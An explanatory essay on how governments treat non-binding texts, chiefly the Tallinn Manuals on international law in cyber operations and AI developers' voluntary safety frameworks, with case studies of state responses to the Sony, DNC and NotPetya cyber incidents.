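# How governments use non-binding expert rule books and voluntary AI safety frameworks

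## What the texts are and who writes them

Governments that deal with cyber operations and advanced artificial intelligence often work with two kinds of non-binding text, expert rule books and safety frameworks. An expert rule book is a set of rules with commentary that specialists draft in a personal capacity. The best-known example is the Tallinn Manual, which covers how international law applies to cyber operations. A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Neither kind of text creates a legal duty by itself, though another law may attach consequences to it. Governments have variously ignored such texts, accepted parts of them, used them alongside sanctions and export controls, and written them into law.

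Otherwise the two have little in common. The Tallinn Manual is an attempt by lawyers to describe law that already applied to every state, whereas a safety framework is a company's description of its own future conduct.

### The Tallinn Manuals

In 2007, cyber attacks on Estonia knocked out the websites of all its ministries, two major banks and several political parties (Tanodomdej, *The Tallinn Manuals and the Making of the International Law*, 2019). Governments had not agreed on how international law, most of it older than the internet, applied to such an event. In 2009, the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn, the Estonian capital, invited a group of experts to write an account of how the law applied. Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, directed the work. The Centre does research and training, and now serves 39 member and partner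 nations (Belfer Center, *Securing Tomorrow*, 2026).

The group held eight three-day meetings between 2010 and 2012 and published a book in 2013. It contained 95 rules, according to *The Tallinn Manual as an international event* (ICDS, 2013), a review from an Estonian think tank. The rules covered when a state may use force and how it must fight once an armed conflict has begun. Most hostile cyber activity falls well short of force or armed conflict, so the Centre convened a second group to cover the law of peacetime. Tallinn Manual 2.0 came out in 2017 with 154 rules and replaced the 2013 edition. CCDCOE credits it to nineteen experts, but it has two sets of authors, because it kept most of the 2013 rules, with small changes that only the original group approved.

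Every expert in the group responsible for a rule had to agree to it. Observers joined the discussions but could not block a rule; in the first group, they came from the Red Cross, NATO and US Cyber Command. The experts recorded their disagreements in the commentary below each rule, using set phrases that Jensen, a member of both groups, explains in the article *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*. "Some of the Experts" usually means several people or a small minority. "A few of the Experts" means one, sometimes two. "The Experts acknowledged a view" means that nobody in the group held the view but they thought it legitimate.

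Rule 32, on spying, shows how much this arrangement leaves open. The experts agreed that peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, but that the method may. They could not agree on whether remote spying becomes unlawful once its effects are severe enough, as The Cipher Brief noted in a review. A majority thought that a spy who hacks a system while physically inside the country violates its sovereignty. A government lawyer can therefore cite the same few pages in support of quite different advice. In the *Lieber Studies Making and Shaping LOAC Volume*, a Lieber Institute post about expert manuals on the law of armed conflict, Schmitt says the Manuals succeeded partly because states seldom felt constrained by them. This latitude also makes it harder to tell whether a state has followed the Manual.

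Experts who agreed on a rule's wording could still disagree about its basis. Under Rule 4, a state must not conduct cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. The commentary gives the example of an agent who uses a USB stick to plant malware in another country's systems. Gary Corn, then the senior legal adviser at US Cyber Command, objected that sovereignty is a background principle from which states have built specific prohibitions, not a rule that can itself be broken. In the same year Jensen, who had sat in the group that adopted Rule 4 unanimously, proposed a third view, that sovereignty is a principle whose force varies with the domain, as it already does between land, sea, air and space.

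States kept their distance from the 2013 Manual. For the second, the Dutch foreign ministry invited them to comment on drafts at three two-day sessions, which became known as the Hague Process. The sessions followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Some states also sent written comments, and Schmitt reports in *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* that the text changed in many cases as a result. Attendance is usually given as fifty states, but accounts differ slightly. Schmitt counts over fifty states and international organisations together, while Jensen counts more than fifty states, including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Lawfare's *Tallinn 2.0* describes a 2015 consultation attended by legal advisers from over 35 states, including Russia, China, India and Brazil.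 Most of these states were neither Western nor in NATO. The experts had the final say on the text, and governments that took part were not approving it or committing themselves to anything.

The consultation was partly an attempt to make up for the first group's narrow membership. By Tanodomdej's count, seven of its 19 experts came from the United States and none from Russia, China, Iran or Israel. The ICDS reviewer noted that the group also had no one from the former Warsaw Pact countries, and that it regularly cited the military manuals of only Canada, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Tallinn 2.0 and a Chinese View on the Tallinn Process* (Deeks, 2015) reports that Huang Zhixiong, a law professor at Wuhan University, complained of a purely Western perspective at a 2015 conference. Huang also objected that the 2013 group had set the bar too low for calling a cyber operation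 a use of force and for invoking self-defence.

Huang then joined the second group, as did experts from Japan, Thailand, Israel and Belarus, but Western lawyers remained the majority. The experts claimed to report what states in general accept as law, and a group that mostly knows the practice of a few allied states is badly placed to do that. Defenders answer that nationality should not matter because everyone served in a personal capacity, which would be a good answer if the book were only a work of scholarship. Tanodomdej concludes that some of the rules overlook the practice of other states active in cyber operations. The Hague Process reduced this problem for the peacetime rules, but it came too late to do as much for the rules on war, which the 2013 group had already settled.

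### How a description of the law can change it

Customary international law is unwritten and, unlike a treaty, binds states without their signature. It forms when states generally behave in a certain way and believe that the law requires or permits them to, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, pointed out in 1969 that states almost always observe ceremony and protocol, but out of courtesy or tradition, so no legal duty follows. By contrast, governments respect a visiting head of state's immunity even when they would much rather make an arrest, and they give legal reasons for doing so. Once a customary rule exists, it binds every state, with a possible exception for one that objected persistently while the rule was forming.

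In cyberspace both elements are hard to observe. States classify most of what they do, and for years few of them explained what they thought the law was. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) reports that only 37 had published positions even in October 2026. The Tallinn experts therefore found hardly any custom specific to cyber operations. They took general rules that they considered settled, such as the ban on the use of force, and worked out what each would mean for computers and networks. They presented the result as *lex lata*, the law as it is, and said it included no *lex ferenda*, the law as someone would like it to be.

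If a Tallinn rule correctly states customary law, all states are bound by that custom, and the book is evidence of it. The Statute of the International Court of Justice lists the writings of the most highly qualified scholars as a "subsidiary means" for determining the law, but a court may find this evidence weak. Three of the Court's judges found it weak in a 2002 case between Congo and Belgium. Scholars had asserted a wide power to try foreigners for crimes abroad, and the judges replied that such writings cannot prove a practice where virtually none exists.

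A restatement can influence the law when states adopt its readings as their own. Suppose a foreign ministry with two international lawyers has to respond to an attack on the country's power grid. The lawyers have about a day, and they also handle fisheries and extradition. They open the Manual, choose one of the readings in the commentary, and draft a statement that the operation violated sovereignty. Once the minister publishes it, the statement is *opinio juris*, because a state has said what it believes the law to be. If enough ministries do the same, and state practice agrees, the reading becomes custom, whether or not it was custom when the experts wrote it down. Schmitt has been open about hoping for this, and in 2017 The CyberWire quoted him as wanting a critical mass of state opinions that would "morph into rules of the game".

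Expert manuals influenced treaty law long before the Tallinn Manuals. In 1880 the Institut de Droit International, a private association of scholars, published the Oxford Manual on the laws of land war. Together with a declaration that states never ratified, it heavily influenced the regulations that states attached to the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907. The Nuremberg tribunal later held that those regulations had become customary law. As evidence that the Tallinn Manuals have been influential too, Schmitt's Lieber Institute post points to citations in the French and Danish military manuals and to the growing number of states that treat sovereignty as a rule. Schmitt directed the project, and citations are weaker evidence than they look because a state may cite a book for a view it already held. But the post gives a convincing reason for the attention the Manuals received, which is that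 there was almost nothing else to read when they appeared. Deeks similarly argued in 2015 that states with strong cyber forces had little reason to reveal how they applied the law, so the experts' view drew attention that was "possibly over-weighted".

The book is also usable partly because it claims to restate existing law. In *Lex Lata Comes with a Date*, Boer argues that the experts had no real choice but to make this claim, because a legal adviser who must brief a minister needs to know what the law is now and has no use for proposals. Boer thinks the drawback is that such a claim holds for a particular day, which for the 2017 edition was in June 2016. If states later behave differently, the experts can reply that the law has since changed or that the commentary left room for it, which makes the claim very hard to refute. In a 2013 talk that Boer quotes, Schmitt predicted that states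 would not accept some of the rules. He was sure, for instance, that the United States would treat a hugely disruptive cyber attack as an armed attack even if it caused no damage or injury.

In 2021 CCDCOE launched Tallinn Manual 3.0, a five-year project to revise the rules in light of what states had done and declared since the 2017 edition. It opened an online tool through which experts anywhere could suggest changes, and said that the new edition would stay non-binding. Schmitt, who is again the director, said in the University of Reading's announcement that the revision was prompted by states now taking their own positions. He shares the general editorship with Marko Milanovic, whose author page, Just Security's *Marko Milanovic*, describes the project as ongoing. In 2013 the Estonian reviewer had said that the first group should have included lawyers from post-communist Europe, and had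 named Milanovic as one of them. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (2025) reports work on the peaceful settlement of disputes, presumably for the new edition. The five years end in 2026, but as of early December there is no public sign of a finished text or a release date, and the 2017 edition remains the current one.

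### The parts of a safety framework

Safety frameworks are newer and shorter than the Manuals, and a single company writes each one. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with a framework in November 2025, and the number had more than doubled within the year. Titles vary, but most frameworks have the same four parts. The developer names a risk, describes the capability level at which a model would make that risk serious, chooses a test for whether a model has reached that level, and commits to safeguards if it has. An invented company, Northlake, can show how the parts fit together.

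The risk Northlake names is that people with little skill will use its model to break into water and power utilities. Its framework covers only severe risks, so it leaves out lesser harms such as defaced websites.

Northlake then sets a capability threshold. It writes that the risk becomes serious once a model can, without expert help, break into at least a quarter of utility networks with ordinary defences. Because the threshold describes an ability, Northlake can act before a real attack happens.

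Northlake's engineers build 20 replica networks, give the model good hacking tools, and remove its training to refuse, since a determined user might get round that training anyway. The model attacks each replica once. Luck plays a large part in so small a test, so a careful developer sets the alarm below the 25% threshold, which would be five successes. If the attempts are independent and the model's true success rate is exactly 25%, it will succeed four times or fewer about 41% of the time. With the alarm at five, Northlake would then wrongly conclude that the model is below the threshold. Setting the alarm at three cuts the chance of that error to about 9%, but it also causes some false alarms. A much weaker model, with a true success rate of 5%, will still set off the alarm about 8% of the time, so the developer has to accept that it will sometimes act without need.

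Northlake's model breaks into four replicas. That is less than a quarter but above the alarm threshold, so Northlake must put safeguards in place. One set limits what customers can do, through filters that block requests for help with attacks, identity checks for security professionals who need more access, and monitoring of suspicious accounts. Another protects the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any filter. Northlake must not release the model until these protections are ready.

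Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger protections on new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make biological weapons. These included tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

Northlake made every decision in the example. It picked the risk and the number, built the replicas and interpreted the result, and it can rewrite the document next month. That is why a framework is non-binding. A company's published plan for itself is not normally a contract with the public, and it doesn't need a regulator's approval. However, a company that deceives its investors about its safety practices may break securities law, and some statutes now require developers to publish a framework and follow it. The legal status of the real frameworks is a separate question from how good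 they are and whether developers keep to them.

### Where the line with binding law runs

Expert rule books and voluntary AI safety frameworks both resemble other kinds of text, and titles and wording do not reliably distinguish them. States have called some treaties "declarations", and many company policies use the word "must" repeatedly. It is more useful to ask who adopted the text and where any legal duty would come from.

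| Text | Who adopts it | Where a legal duty could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | States | Their consent to be bound |
| Political declaration | Governments | Nowhere; the promise is political |
| Technical standard | A standards body | A contract or law that refers to it |
| Statute | A legislature | The legislature's own authority |
| Expert rule book | Specialists in a personal capacity | Custom or a treaty, where a rule states it correctly |
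| Safety framework | One AI developer | A law that requires the developer to follow it |

The Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged the risks of advanced AI, is a political declaration and creates no more legal duty than the Tallinn Manual. But governments adopted the Declaration in their own name, so it is direct evidence of their views, while the Manual is only evidence of what nineteen or so lawyers thought those views were. ISO/IEC 42001, a technical standard for managing AI within an organisation, comes from an international standards committee and sets the same requirements for everyone, and an outside auditor can certify a company against it. Nobody could certify a rival against Northlake's safety framework, because its threshold and tests are specific to Northlake.

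The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models fits none of these rows neatly. The EU's AI Act is a statute that binds companies directly. It sets fairly general duties for providers of such models and requires the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to encourage codes of practice that fill in the detail. Independent experts led the drafting of the Code, with comments from companies, researchers and civil society, and it came out in July 2025. So far the process resembles the one in Tallinn, in that specialists write, governments comment, and nobody has to sign. The Code also involves the other kind of text, because its chapter on safety and security calls for developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework.

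The texts differ in who requested them and why. The Tallinn experts worked at the invitation of a research centre and needed no government's approval to publish. The Code's experts wrote for a public authority under the Act, which already allowed providers to show compliance by following the Code. A provider may still refuse to sign and prove compliance in another way, so the Code remains non-binding in the strict sense.

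The three texts differ in what would change if they disappeared. Without the Tallinn Manual, states would have the same legal duties they have now, but their lawyers would have a harder time finding them. If Northlake withdrew its framework, the commitments in it would end too, unless a statute required them. Without the Code, every provider would still owe the duties in the AI Act, but the signatories would lose their most convenient way of showing that they meet them.

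## What counts as a government using a non-binding text

A foreign ministry that cites the Tallinn Manual in a footnote is using it, and so is a parliament that turns one of its rules into a criminal offence. Anyone who claims that governments "use" or "ignore" such texts therefore needs to say which kind of use they mean. The table separates six degrees of use, with examples involving an invented government and Rule 4 of the Manual, which bans cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty.

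| Degree of use | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioning the text | A defence ministry report cites the Manual | The citation |
| Agreeing with its content | The foreign minister says that cyber operations can violate sovereignty | A public statement of the government's legal view |
| Acting consistently with it | The cyber command stays out of foreign networks | A record of what it did when it had the chance to intrude |
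| Giving it as a reason | The government says it cancelled an operation because of Rule 4 | The explanation, ideally in papers written before the decision |
| Writing it into law | Parliament forbids such operations | The statute, and drafting papers that trace it to the rule |
| Enforcing it | A court convicts an officer who ran one anyway | A judgment or penalty based on the rule |

The degrees are ordered roughly from least to most commitment, but a government can skip any of them. It may act consistently with a rule that no official has ever mentioned, or pass a statute and never prosecute anyone under it. Officials also sometimes mention a rule in order to reject it.

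Lawyers have the most developed tests for agreement and action, because customary law depends on both. The International Law Commission, a UN body that develops and codifies international law, collected these tests in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). The clearest sign of a state's legal belief is an express public statement that the law permits, forbids or requires something. Military manuals, diplomatic letters and court rulings can also show it, and so can a published opinion from the government's own legal adviser, unless the government declined to follow the advice. Statutes are harder to interpret because legislatures mostly pass them for political reasons, and a government can write a rule into national law without agreeing that the rule already bound it. A statute is better evidence when its sponsors said that international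 law required it.

Different parts of a government may also disagree, so the Commission considers all the available evidence of a state's conduct together. One of its examples is Greece, where the supreme court denied a foreign state immunity for its soldiers' wartime acts. The Greek government refused to enforce the judgment, a special high court took the opposite view, and the supreme court later changed its position. The International Court of Justice concluded that Greek practice as a whole contradicted the original ruling. For the same reason, one approving footnote in a navy handbook is weak evidence of what a whole government thinks.

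Governments can more easily act in line with a rule when it is vague. According to Just Security, the experts drafted the Manual's rules broadly because each one needed unanimous support.

### Conformity and influence

A government conforms to a text when its conduct matches what the text requires. The text has influenced the government only if, without it, the government would have acted, spoken or legislated differently. An outsider can sometimes see conformity directly, but judging influence means estimating what the government would have done without the text.

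Suppose three states, Avia, Brenn and Corva, are each in a dispute with a neighbour. In each state, a minister considers shutting down the neighbour's railway signals with a cyber operation, but none of them goes ahead. Avia's minister drops the idea after a legal adviser reads out Rule 4. Brenn's minister has no interest in Rule 4 but fears that the neighbour would retaliate against Brenn's power grid. Corva has nobody who could carry out the attack.

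An outside observer can conclude that all three states conformed to Rule 4, but almost nothing else. The observer may not even know that the ministers considered an attack. A lawyer who knew the states' motives could use the Commission's tests to show that only Avia's restraint is evidence of custom. Inaction counts as state practice only if it is deliberate, which the lawyer may not assume. Corva's inaction doesn't count because it had no attack to hold back. Brenn held back deliberately, but out of prudence rather than a sense of legal duty. In its *Asylum* case, the International Court of Justice declined to recognise a customary rule where states seemed to have respected asylum out of political expediency.

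Suppose Avia then states that it respects its neighbour's sovereignty. This is only modest evidence that law restrained Avia, because Brenn and Corva have good reason to say the same, since respect for the law sounds better than fear or incompetence. Say the observer initially considers law, fear and lack of means equally likely explanations for any one state's restraint. The absence of an attack does not change that, since all three explanations predict it. If a state restrained by law would issue such a statement nine times in ten, and any other state five times in ten, the statement raises the chance that law was the reason from 33% to about 47%.

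A government's behaviour is more informative when circumstances change. If Corva hires a cyber team and attacks in the next dispute, it probably held back earlier because it lacked the means. If Brenn leaves a strong neighbour alone but attacks a weak one, fear is the more likely explanation. The case that Avia held back because of legal advice would be most convincing if the attack it decided against was easy, useful and safe, and if its archives later showed that the advice came before the decision.

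Even the archives might not settle the question. Avia's minister may also have feared retaliation. If so, Avia would have held back even without Rule 4, and by the definition above the rule had no influence. That seems too strict, since the minister did act on the legal advice. The definition is still good for judging whether a text was worth writing, but it misses cases where a rule was one of several reasons, each sufficient on its own.

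Avia's adviser could also have found the same ban in court rulings or older textbooks. If so, the influence on Avia came from the law of sovereignty rather than the Tallinn Manual. A widely cited study of the Manual's reception, *A Rule Book on the Shelf?* (Efrony and Shany, 2018), shows how easily a question about the law's influence can become one about the Manual. In an abstract that circulated in June 2018, Efrony and Shany asked how far international law, as reflected in the Manuals, was influencing states. The abstract of the published article, which rests on eleven case studies, refers instead to states' "acceptance of the Tallinn Rules".

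### Boer's objection to the question

Boer wrote *Lex Lata Comes with a Date* in response to that article. The essay objects that Efrony and Shany adopted the Manual's description of itself, and that this settled much of their answer in advance. It takes no position on whether the experts got the law right. Scholars who ask whether states "follow" or "accept" the "Tallinn Rules" assume that the book states existing law. They will then find a gap between the rules and what states do, and wonder whether the experts were wrong or the book is falling out of use.

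The argument starts from Boer's doubtful premise that a manual for legal advisers has to claim to state existing law. In the introduction to the 2017 edition, Schmitt expressly denies that the book is a guide to best practice. This suggests that the experts could have written such a guide, and advisers might well have used it. But the experts wanted to tell advisers what law already bound their governments, and Boer is right that this aim left no room for proposals.

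Boer is right that defenders can blame any mismatch on changes in the law since June 2016. That excuse would have been implausible in 2017 but is much more plausible in 2026 because, according to the Commission, a new customary rule needs widespread practice and some time to form, though no fixed period. Defenders can also argue that the state broke the law, a response Boer does not discuss. According to the International Court of Justice, a customary rule can exist despite conflicting conduct, provided that states have generally treated such conduct as a breach and not as a sign of a new rule. A state that defends itself by claiming an exception within the rule confirms the rule.

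If many governments said that Rule 4 had never been law, the experts could not defend the rule by replying that the law had changed or that those governments were breaking it. Boer is therefore too generous to the experts when he says that their claims would be fundamentally undermined only if states denied that existing law applies to cyberspace at all.

Boer notes that Efrony and Shany avoid the word "compliance", which would imply that the Manual is itself a source of law, but that their verbs come close to implying it. The verbs are weak evidence that they treat the Manual as law, since "Tallinn Rules" is also a convenient short name. Their choice of cases is better evidence, because they left out every cyber operation before 2013, when the first Manual appeared. If the Manual only restates older law, a state could already follow or break that law in 2008. The cut-off makes sense for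 a study of whether governments mention the Manual or give it as a reason, since they could not do either before it existed. It is a poor choice for a study of influence on conduct, because without the earlier incidents as a baseline, one cannot tell whether states behaved any differently once they had the Manual.

Boer's further suggestion that the findings were "somewhat inevitable" goes too far. The framing made it likely that Efrony and Shany would look for a gap, but it did not determine how large a gap they would find, since governments could have cited the Manual in every incident. The objection is still useful because it shows that whether governments use the Manual and whether they follow the law are separate questions. A government that mentions the Manual or gives it as a reason is using it. If a government only agrees with one of the Manual's rules or acts consistently with it,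 the law alone may explain that.

A book's reception still affects its authority. In the International Law Commission's *Subsidiary means for the determination of rules of international law* (2025), the weight of such expert work as evidence of the law depends on several things, including how representative the experts are, how far they agree, how states have received the work, and whether it is still relevant after later developments. A book that many states cite thus becomes better evidence of the law partly because they cite it. The text may still change, since governments have until 1 December 2027 to comment on the 13 draft conclusions that the Commission adopted on first reading in 2026, according to the record of its *Seventy-seventh Session* (2026).

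### Texts that force officials to take a position

A text can also matter to a government that rejects it. In *Interpretation Catalysts in Cyberspace*, Ingber (2017) uses "interpretation catalyst" to mean a trigger that forces an institution to decide how it interprets a legal rule. The trigger also affects the interpretation, because it determines which officials are involved and what pressures they face. A government may reach one view on the treatment of military detainees when defending a lawsuit and another when preparing for a hearing before a human rights body.

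Ingber finds catalysts at two levels in the history of the Manuals. The attacks on Estonia led the NATO centre to commission a book about war, even though the experts concluded that the attacks had not amounted to an armed conflict. The Manuals then led states to work out positions of their own. Once the Dutch invited them to The Hague, governments had to decide whether to send anyone, from which ministry, and with what talking points, even if they disagreed with the draft.

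A text can therefore influence a government that does not conform to it. Suppose a ministry studies Rule 4 and publishes a paper that mentions the Manual but denies that sovereignty is a rule at all. If the ministry would otherwise have published nothing, the Manual changed what the government did, and other states can now cite the paper as evidence of what the law is.

Catalysts also affect which questions states answer. Ingber imagines a "Berlin Manual", prompted by the revelation that Angela Merkel's phone had been tapped. Human rights lawyers would probably have written it, starting from treaties and giving more weight to courts and UN bodies. It would have contained detailed rules on surveillance. The real 2017 Manual devotes about 30 of its more than 600 pages to human rights and about half to the laws of war. One of its rules specifically protects medical computers in wartime, while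 a rule on human rights states only that people have the same rights in cyber-related activities as they otherwise enjoy. Ingber worries that legal advisers will take this vagueness as permission.

The idea is plausible but easy to apply too broadly, since almost anything that prompts a government legal memo would qualify. States had other reasons to take positions, including the incidents themselves and the UN expert groups that reported in 2013 and 2015. The Berlin Manual illustrates the claim but is imaginary, so it isn't evidence. Better evidence would be a position paper that addresses the Manual's questions in the Manual's terms, including some that no incident or UN report had raised. The effect is also limited, since most states still have not published a position thirteen years after the first Manual.

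### The same tests for AI

The six degrees need some adjustment for safety frameworks, because these describe what a company will do. A government cannot keep Northlake's promise to test Northlake's model, but it can mention the framework, endorse its approach, run its own tests with the same threshold, cite the framework as a reason not to regulate, require it by statute, or fine Northlake for breaking it.

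The Commission concluded that the conduct of companies neither creates nor expresses customary law, though it may prompt states to act in ways that do. Even if every developer in the world adopted Northlake's threshold, it would not become a customary rule unless states responded.

Influence is harder to establish. Suppose a legislature requires developers to set capability thresholds, test against them and protect their model weights, as Northlake already does. Some US state laws resemble company frameworks in similar ways. The legislature may have copied Northlake, or both may have borrowed from a common source, such as a research paper or the safety rules for nuclear plants. The influence may also have run the other way, if Northlake expected the bill and wrote its framework to match.

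Dates can rule out some of these explanations. If Northlake published its framework two years before anyone proposed the bill, the framework was not copied from the bill, but both could still have drawn on a common source. Unusual wording is more useful than dates. Many people could independently decide to require testing before release, but a statute with the phrase "a quarter of utility networks with ordinary defences" almost certainly owes it to Northlake, unless an earlier paper contains it too. Drafting papers and committee testimony are better still, where they exist. They might show that legislative staff worked from the framework, or that they never opened it and took the idea from a former Northlake engineer who advised them in person.

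Proof of copying would not show how much the framework affected the law. If Northlake had published nothing, the legislature might have passed a stricter law, a weaker one or none at all. The most useful document would be a draft of the bill written before the staff read the framework.

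## How states treated the Tallinn Manual in eleven cyber incidents

Dan Efrony, a former chief lawyer of the Israeli military, and Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, studied how governments treated the Tallinn Manual in eleven cyber operations that took place after its first edition came out. Their article, *A Rule Book on the Shelf?*, examines whether governments named the culprit, what they said about the law, and how they responded.

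In five of the eleven cases, no government officially said who was responsible. In four, a government clearly did, and the other two fell in between. No victim state publicly claimed to have suffered a use of force or an armed attack, the graver kind of force that entitles a state to fight back in self-defence.

The absence of claims that a cyber operation was a use of force is only weak evidence that states disregarded the Manual. Under Rule 69, a cyber operation is a use of force only if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would qualify. The experts agreed that Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges, met this standard. Operations that steal or erase data rarely come close, so even a government that fully accepted Rule 69 would usually not have called them uses of force. A better test is whether states complained of lesser breaches,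 such as a violation of sovereignty or an intervention in their internal affairs.

Even that test is a little unfair to the Manual, because its detailed peacetime rules came out only in February 2017, after two of the best-known incidents in the study, the attacks on Sony Pictures and the Democratic National Committee. The 2013 edition discussed sovereignty and countermeasures only briefly and focused on the law of war. The NotPetya attack of June 2017 is a better test of the 2017 edition, which states had helped to revise.

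### Sony Pictures

On 24 November 2014, a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace displayed an image of a skeleton and a list of threats on staff computers at Sony Pictures in California. The group had copied unreleased films, salary lists and years of email, and had erased the data on thousands of computers. Sony was about to release *The Interview*, a comedy in which the CIA recruits two journalists to kill Kim Jong Un. In December the group threatened cinemas that showed the film. The large US chains dropped it, and Sony cancelled the release.

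On 19 December the FBI announced that it had enough information to conclude that the North Korean government was responsible. It called such acts "outside the bounds of acceptable state behavior", a phrase that could apply to unlawful acts or merely improper ones. President Obama promised a proportional response at a time and place of his choosing, and two days later called the attack cyber-vandalism, not an act of war. International law requires both countermeasures and self-defence to be proportional, but Obama did not say which law North Korea had broken.

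Within days North Korea lost its few internet connections for more than nine hours, and it blamed the United States. A State Department spokesperson said only that some US responses would be visible and others might not be. In January 2015 the United States imposed sanctions on three North Korean organisations and ten individuals. Michael McCaul, chair of the House homeland security committee, said in March that the outage had been retaliation, but the administration never confirmed it.

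In December 2014, Schmitt, who directed work on both editions of the Manual, argued publicly that the attack fell short of an armed attack but violated US sovereignty. US officials did not use his argument.

### The Democratic National Committee

Russian hackers broke into the network of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the US Democratic Party. One group got in during 2015 and another in the spring of 2016. On 22 July 2016, three days before the party's convention, WikiLeaks published nearly 20,000 DNC emails. Some showed officials favouring Hillary Clinton over Bernie Sanders, and the DNC's chair resigned.

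The US government publicly blamed Russia on 7 October. On 29 December it expelled 35 Russian officials, closed two Russian compounds and imposed sanctions on nine organisations and people, including the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Obama called this a response to a "violation of established international norms of behavior" and said the government would take further action, some of which it would not publicise. His use of "norms" left open whether Russia had broken international law, because a UN group of government experts had endorsed eleven voluntary norms for cyberspace the year before and had kept them separate from its account of international law.

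Between the accusation and the expulsions, the State Department's legal adviser, Brian Egan, said in a speech at Berkeley that a cyber operation would clearly violate the rule against intervention if it interfered with another country's ability to hold an election or manipulated the results. That is close to Rule 66 of the Manual, but Egan did not apply the rule against intervention to the DNC hack.

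Caution was legally defensible because an intervention is unlawful only if it is coercive, meaning that it deprives a state of free choice in a matter that is its own to decide. Changing vote totals would clearly do that, but it is much less clear that publishing genuine emails does, since voters remain free to decide how to respond to them. The US government may therefore have accepted the rule but doubted that it applied in this case.

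### NotPetya

Many Ukrainian companies file their taxes with a program called M.E.Doc. On 27 June 2017, hackers used the program's update system to send malware to its customers. The malware, which researchers named NotPetya, displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their scrambled data even if they paid. It struck Ukrainian ministries, banks and an airport, then spread through company networks to many other victims, including the Danish shipping group Maersk and the US drug maker Merck. The White House later put the damage at about $10 billion.

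Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days. On 30 June a researcher at CCDCOE, the centre in Tallinn that had commissioned the Manual, said that the attack might violate sovereignty if a state was behind it, and that the victims might then be entitled to take countermeasures. The Manual's reading was therefore in the news, where any foreign ministry could have found it.

The United Kingdom and the United States waited until 15 February 2018 to accuse the Russian military of the NotPetya attack. Denmark, Australia, Canada and New Zealand supported them. A British minister said that the attack "showed a continued disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty", which is closer to the language of Rule 4 than anything US officials had said about Sony or the DNC, but the minister did not accuse Russia of breaking the law. The White House called the attack reckless and indiscriminate. Indiscriminate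 attacks violate the law of war, and Russia and Ukraine had been fighting since 2014, but the White House did not say that the law of war applied. The US Treasury announced sanctions in March, citing both NotPetya and the interference in the 2016 election.

### Optional law, parallel tracks and graded enforcement

Efrony and Shany describe three strategies that states use: treating the legal framework as optional, acting on parallel tracks, and enforcing the rules against only some violations.

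A government treats the legal framework as optional when it decides case by case whether to invoke the law at all. The US did this after the DNC hack. Its top international lawyer explained the rule on elections in November. Seven weeks later, when the president punished Russia for interfering in an election, he did not mention that rule, although his government knew it.

A government that uses parallel tracks acknowledges and explains some of its actions but not others. After the Sony hack, the United States acknowledged its sanctions. If it also caused the North Korean outage, it did so without acknowledgment, and no one had to say whether the outage was a lawful countermeasure or a breach. Such covert action has little effect on customary law. The International Law Commission's 2018 commentary notes that practice must be known to other states to contribute to a customary rule, and that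 confidential conduct can hardly do so until someone reveals it.

Graded enforcement means that a government responds firmly to some operations and lets others pass, even if they look equally unlawful. On 23 December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in western Ukraine. US investigators confirmed early in 2016 that a cyber attack had caused the outage, but the US government did not publicly name a culprit at the time. NotPetya, by contrast, drew a joint accusation and sanctions within nine months. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged officers of one GRU unit with both attacks. The power grid attack was arguably the graver breach, since it shut off a vital service, but NotPetya cost Western companies billions.

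The three strategies differ in how strongly they count against the Manual. Selective enforcement is the weakest evidence, because international law gives an injured state the right to respond but does not normally oblige it to. A government that enforces selectively may therefore accept every rule in the Manual. Secrecy is harder to reconcile with acceptance, although states have always spied and sabotaged in secret while accepting that there was law on the subject. Optionality is the strongest evidence, because governments that believed the rules bound everyone would probably say so at least when they had a strong case and a culprit they were already willing to name.

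### Why retorsion needs no legal argument

How a state responds to an attack affects how much it has to say about the law.

| Response | Example | What the state must claim |
|---|---|---|
| Retorsion | Expelling diplomats | Nothing about the other state's legal duties |
| Countermeasure | Disabling a government server in the other state | That the other state broke international law |
| Self-defence | Bombing the building the hackers work in | That the other state carried out an armed attack |

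Retorsion is unfriendly but lawful, so a state needs no legal justification for it. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the treaty that governs embassies, lets a host state expel a diplomat at any time "without having to explain its decision". A government may also refuse visas or cancel a summit. Most sanctions are retorsion too, but freezing the other state's own assets may breach its immunity or a treaty, and would then need a justification. Governments can also bring criminal charges under domestic law. In July 2018, US prosecutors indicted twelve GRU officers under US statutes over the DNC hack and related operations, so they did not have to show that Russia had broken international law.

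A countermeasure is an act that would be unlawful if the other state had not broken the law first. The injured state therefore has to identify a breach and be right that the other state was responsible. Before acting, it must normally call on that state to stop. The response must be proportionate, may not involve force, and must end when the breach does, because its purpose is to make the other state comply with the law, not to punish it. A government that openly takes a countermeasure is therefore publicly taking the legal position that the other state broke the law, even if it would rather not take one.

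All the acknowledged responses to the Sony and DNC hacks and to NotPetya could be classed as retorsion (unfriendly but lawful acts) or ordinary law enforcement. This weakens the case that states rejected the Manual, because a cautious lawyer who applied it might well have recommended sanctions and a public statement. The Manual treats retorsion as lawful and allows countermeasures only under certain conditions.

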